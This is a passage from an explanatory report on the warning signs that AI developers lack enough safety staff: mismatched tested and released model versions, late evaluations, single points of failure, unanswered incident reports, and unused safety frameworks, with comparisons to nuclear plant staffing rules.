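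A developer may release a different version of a model from the one that was tested. Mistral kept training Large 4 while its partners tested the preview, though it may have repeated the important tests on the final version. Customers can ask for the version number on the test report and compare it with that of the model they received.

Safety evaluation results that arrive after launch are another sign of understaffing. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use "rather than after", which suggests that the work had been coming too late. Late paperwork is weaker evidence, because a provider acting in good faith can send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one without delay. But the provider must finish the assessment before it puts the model on the market.

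In small companies, work probably often stops when one person is away. Nobody seems to have documented a case at an AI developer, but outsiders rarely know who was on leave. Managers can compare the dates of test runs and closed alerts with leave records to see whether there is a gap whenever a particular employee is away. Nuclear plants treat unexpected absences as urgent. NuScale's approved plan, for example, lets a crew fall below its minimum for at most two hours after one, and only if the plant immediately starts looking for a replacement.

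DeepSeek, which had no security contact when researchers found its exposed database in 2025, is the clearest case of unanswered incident reports. Any developer can check how it handles reports by sending one to its own public address on a Friday evening and timing the reply.

The last sign is a safety framework that nobody applies. xAI has published one with risk thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One check is to ask for the most recent decision made under the framework, with the date, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. If the framework is in use, these records will exist even when every model has passed.

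These signs can have causes other than a shortage of staff. If staff found a fault and the company launched anyway, it needs to give them more authority. If nobody had time to look, the company needs more staff or fewer releases. DeepSeek could have added its missing contact address with almost no effort, so the omission looks more like neglect than a lack of staff.

A company can tell more from its own records of hours. NEI's paper describes monitoring staffing throughout a plant's life, because the right number can change with the design or the operating procedures. After each release, a developer can compare the planned work with the actual work, including time borrowed from other teams. If the company of 300 planned 12 person-months for each release and the last one took 18, its yearly work is 83 person-months, and it needs nine safety staff instead of seven.
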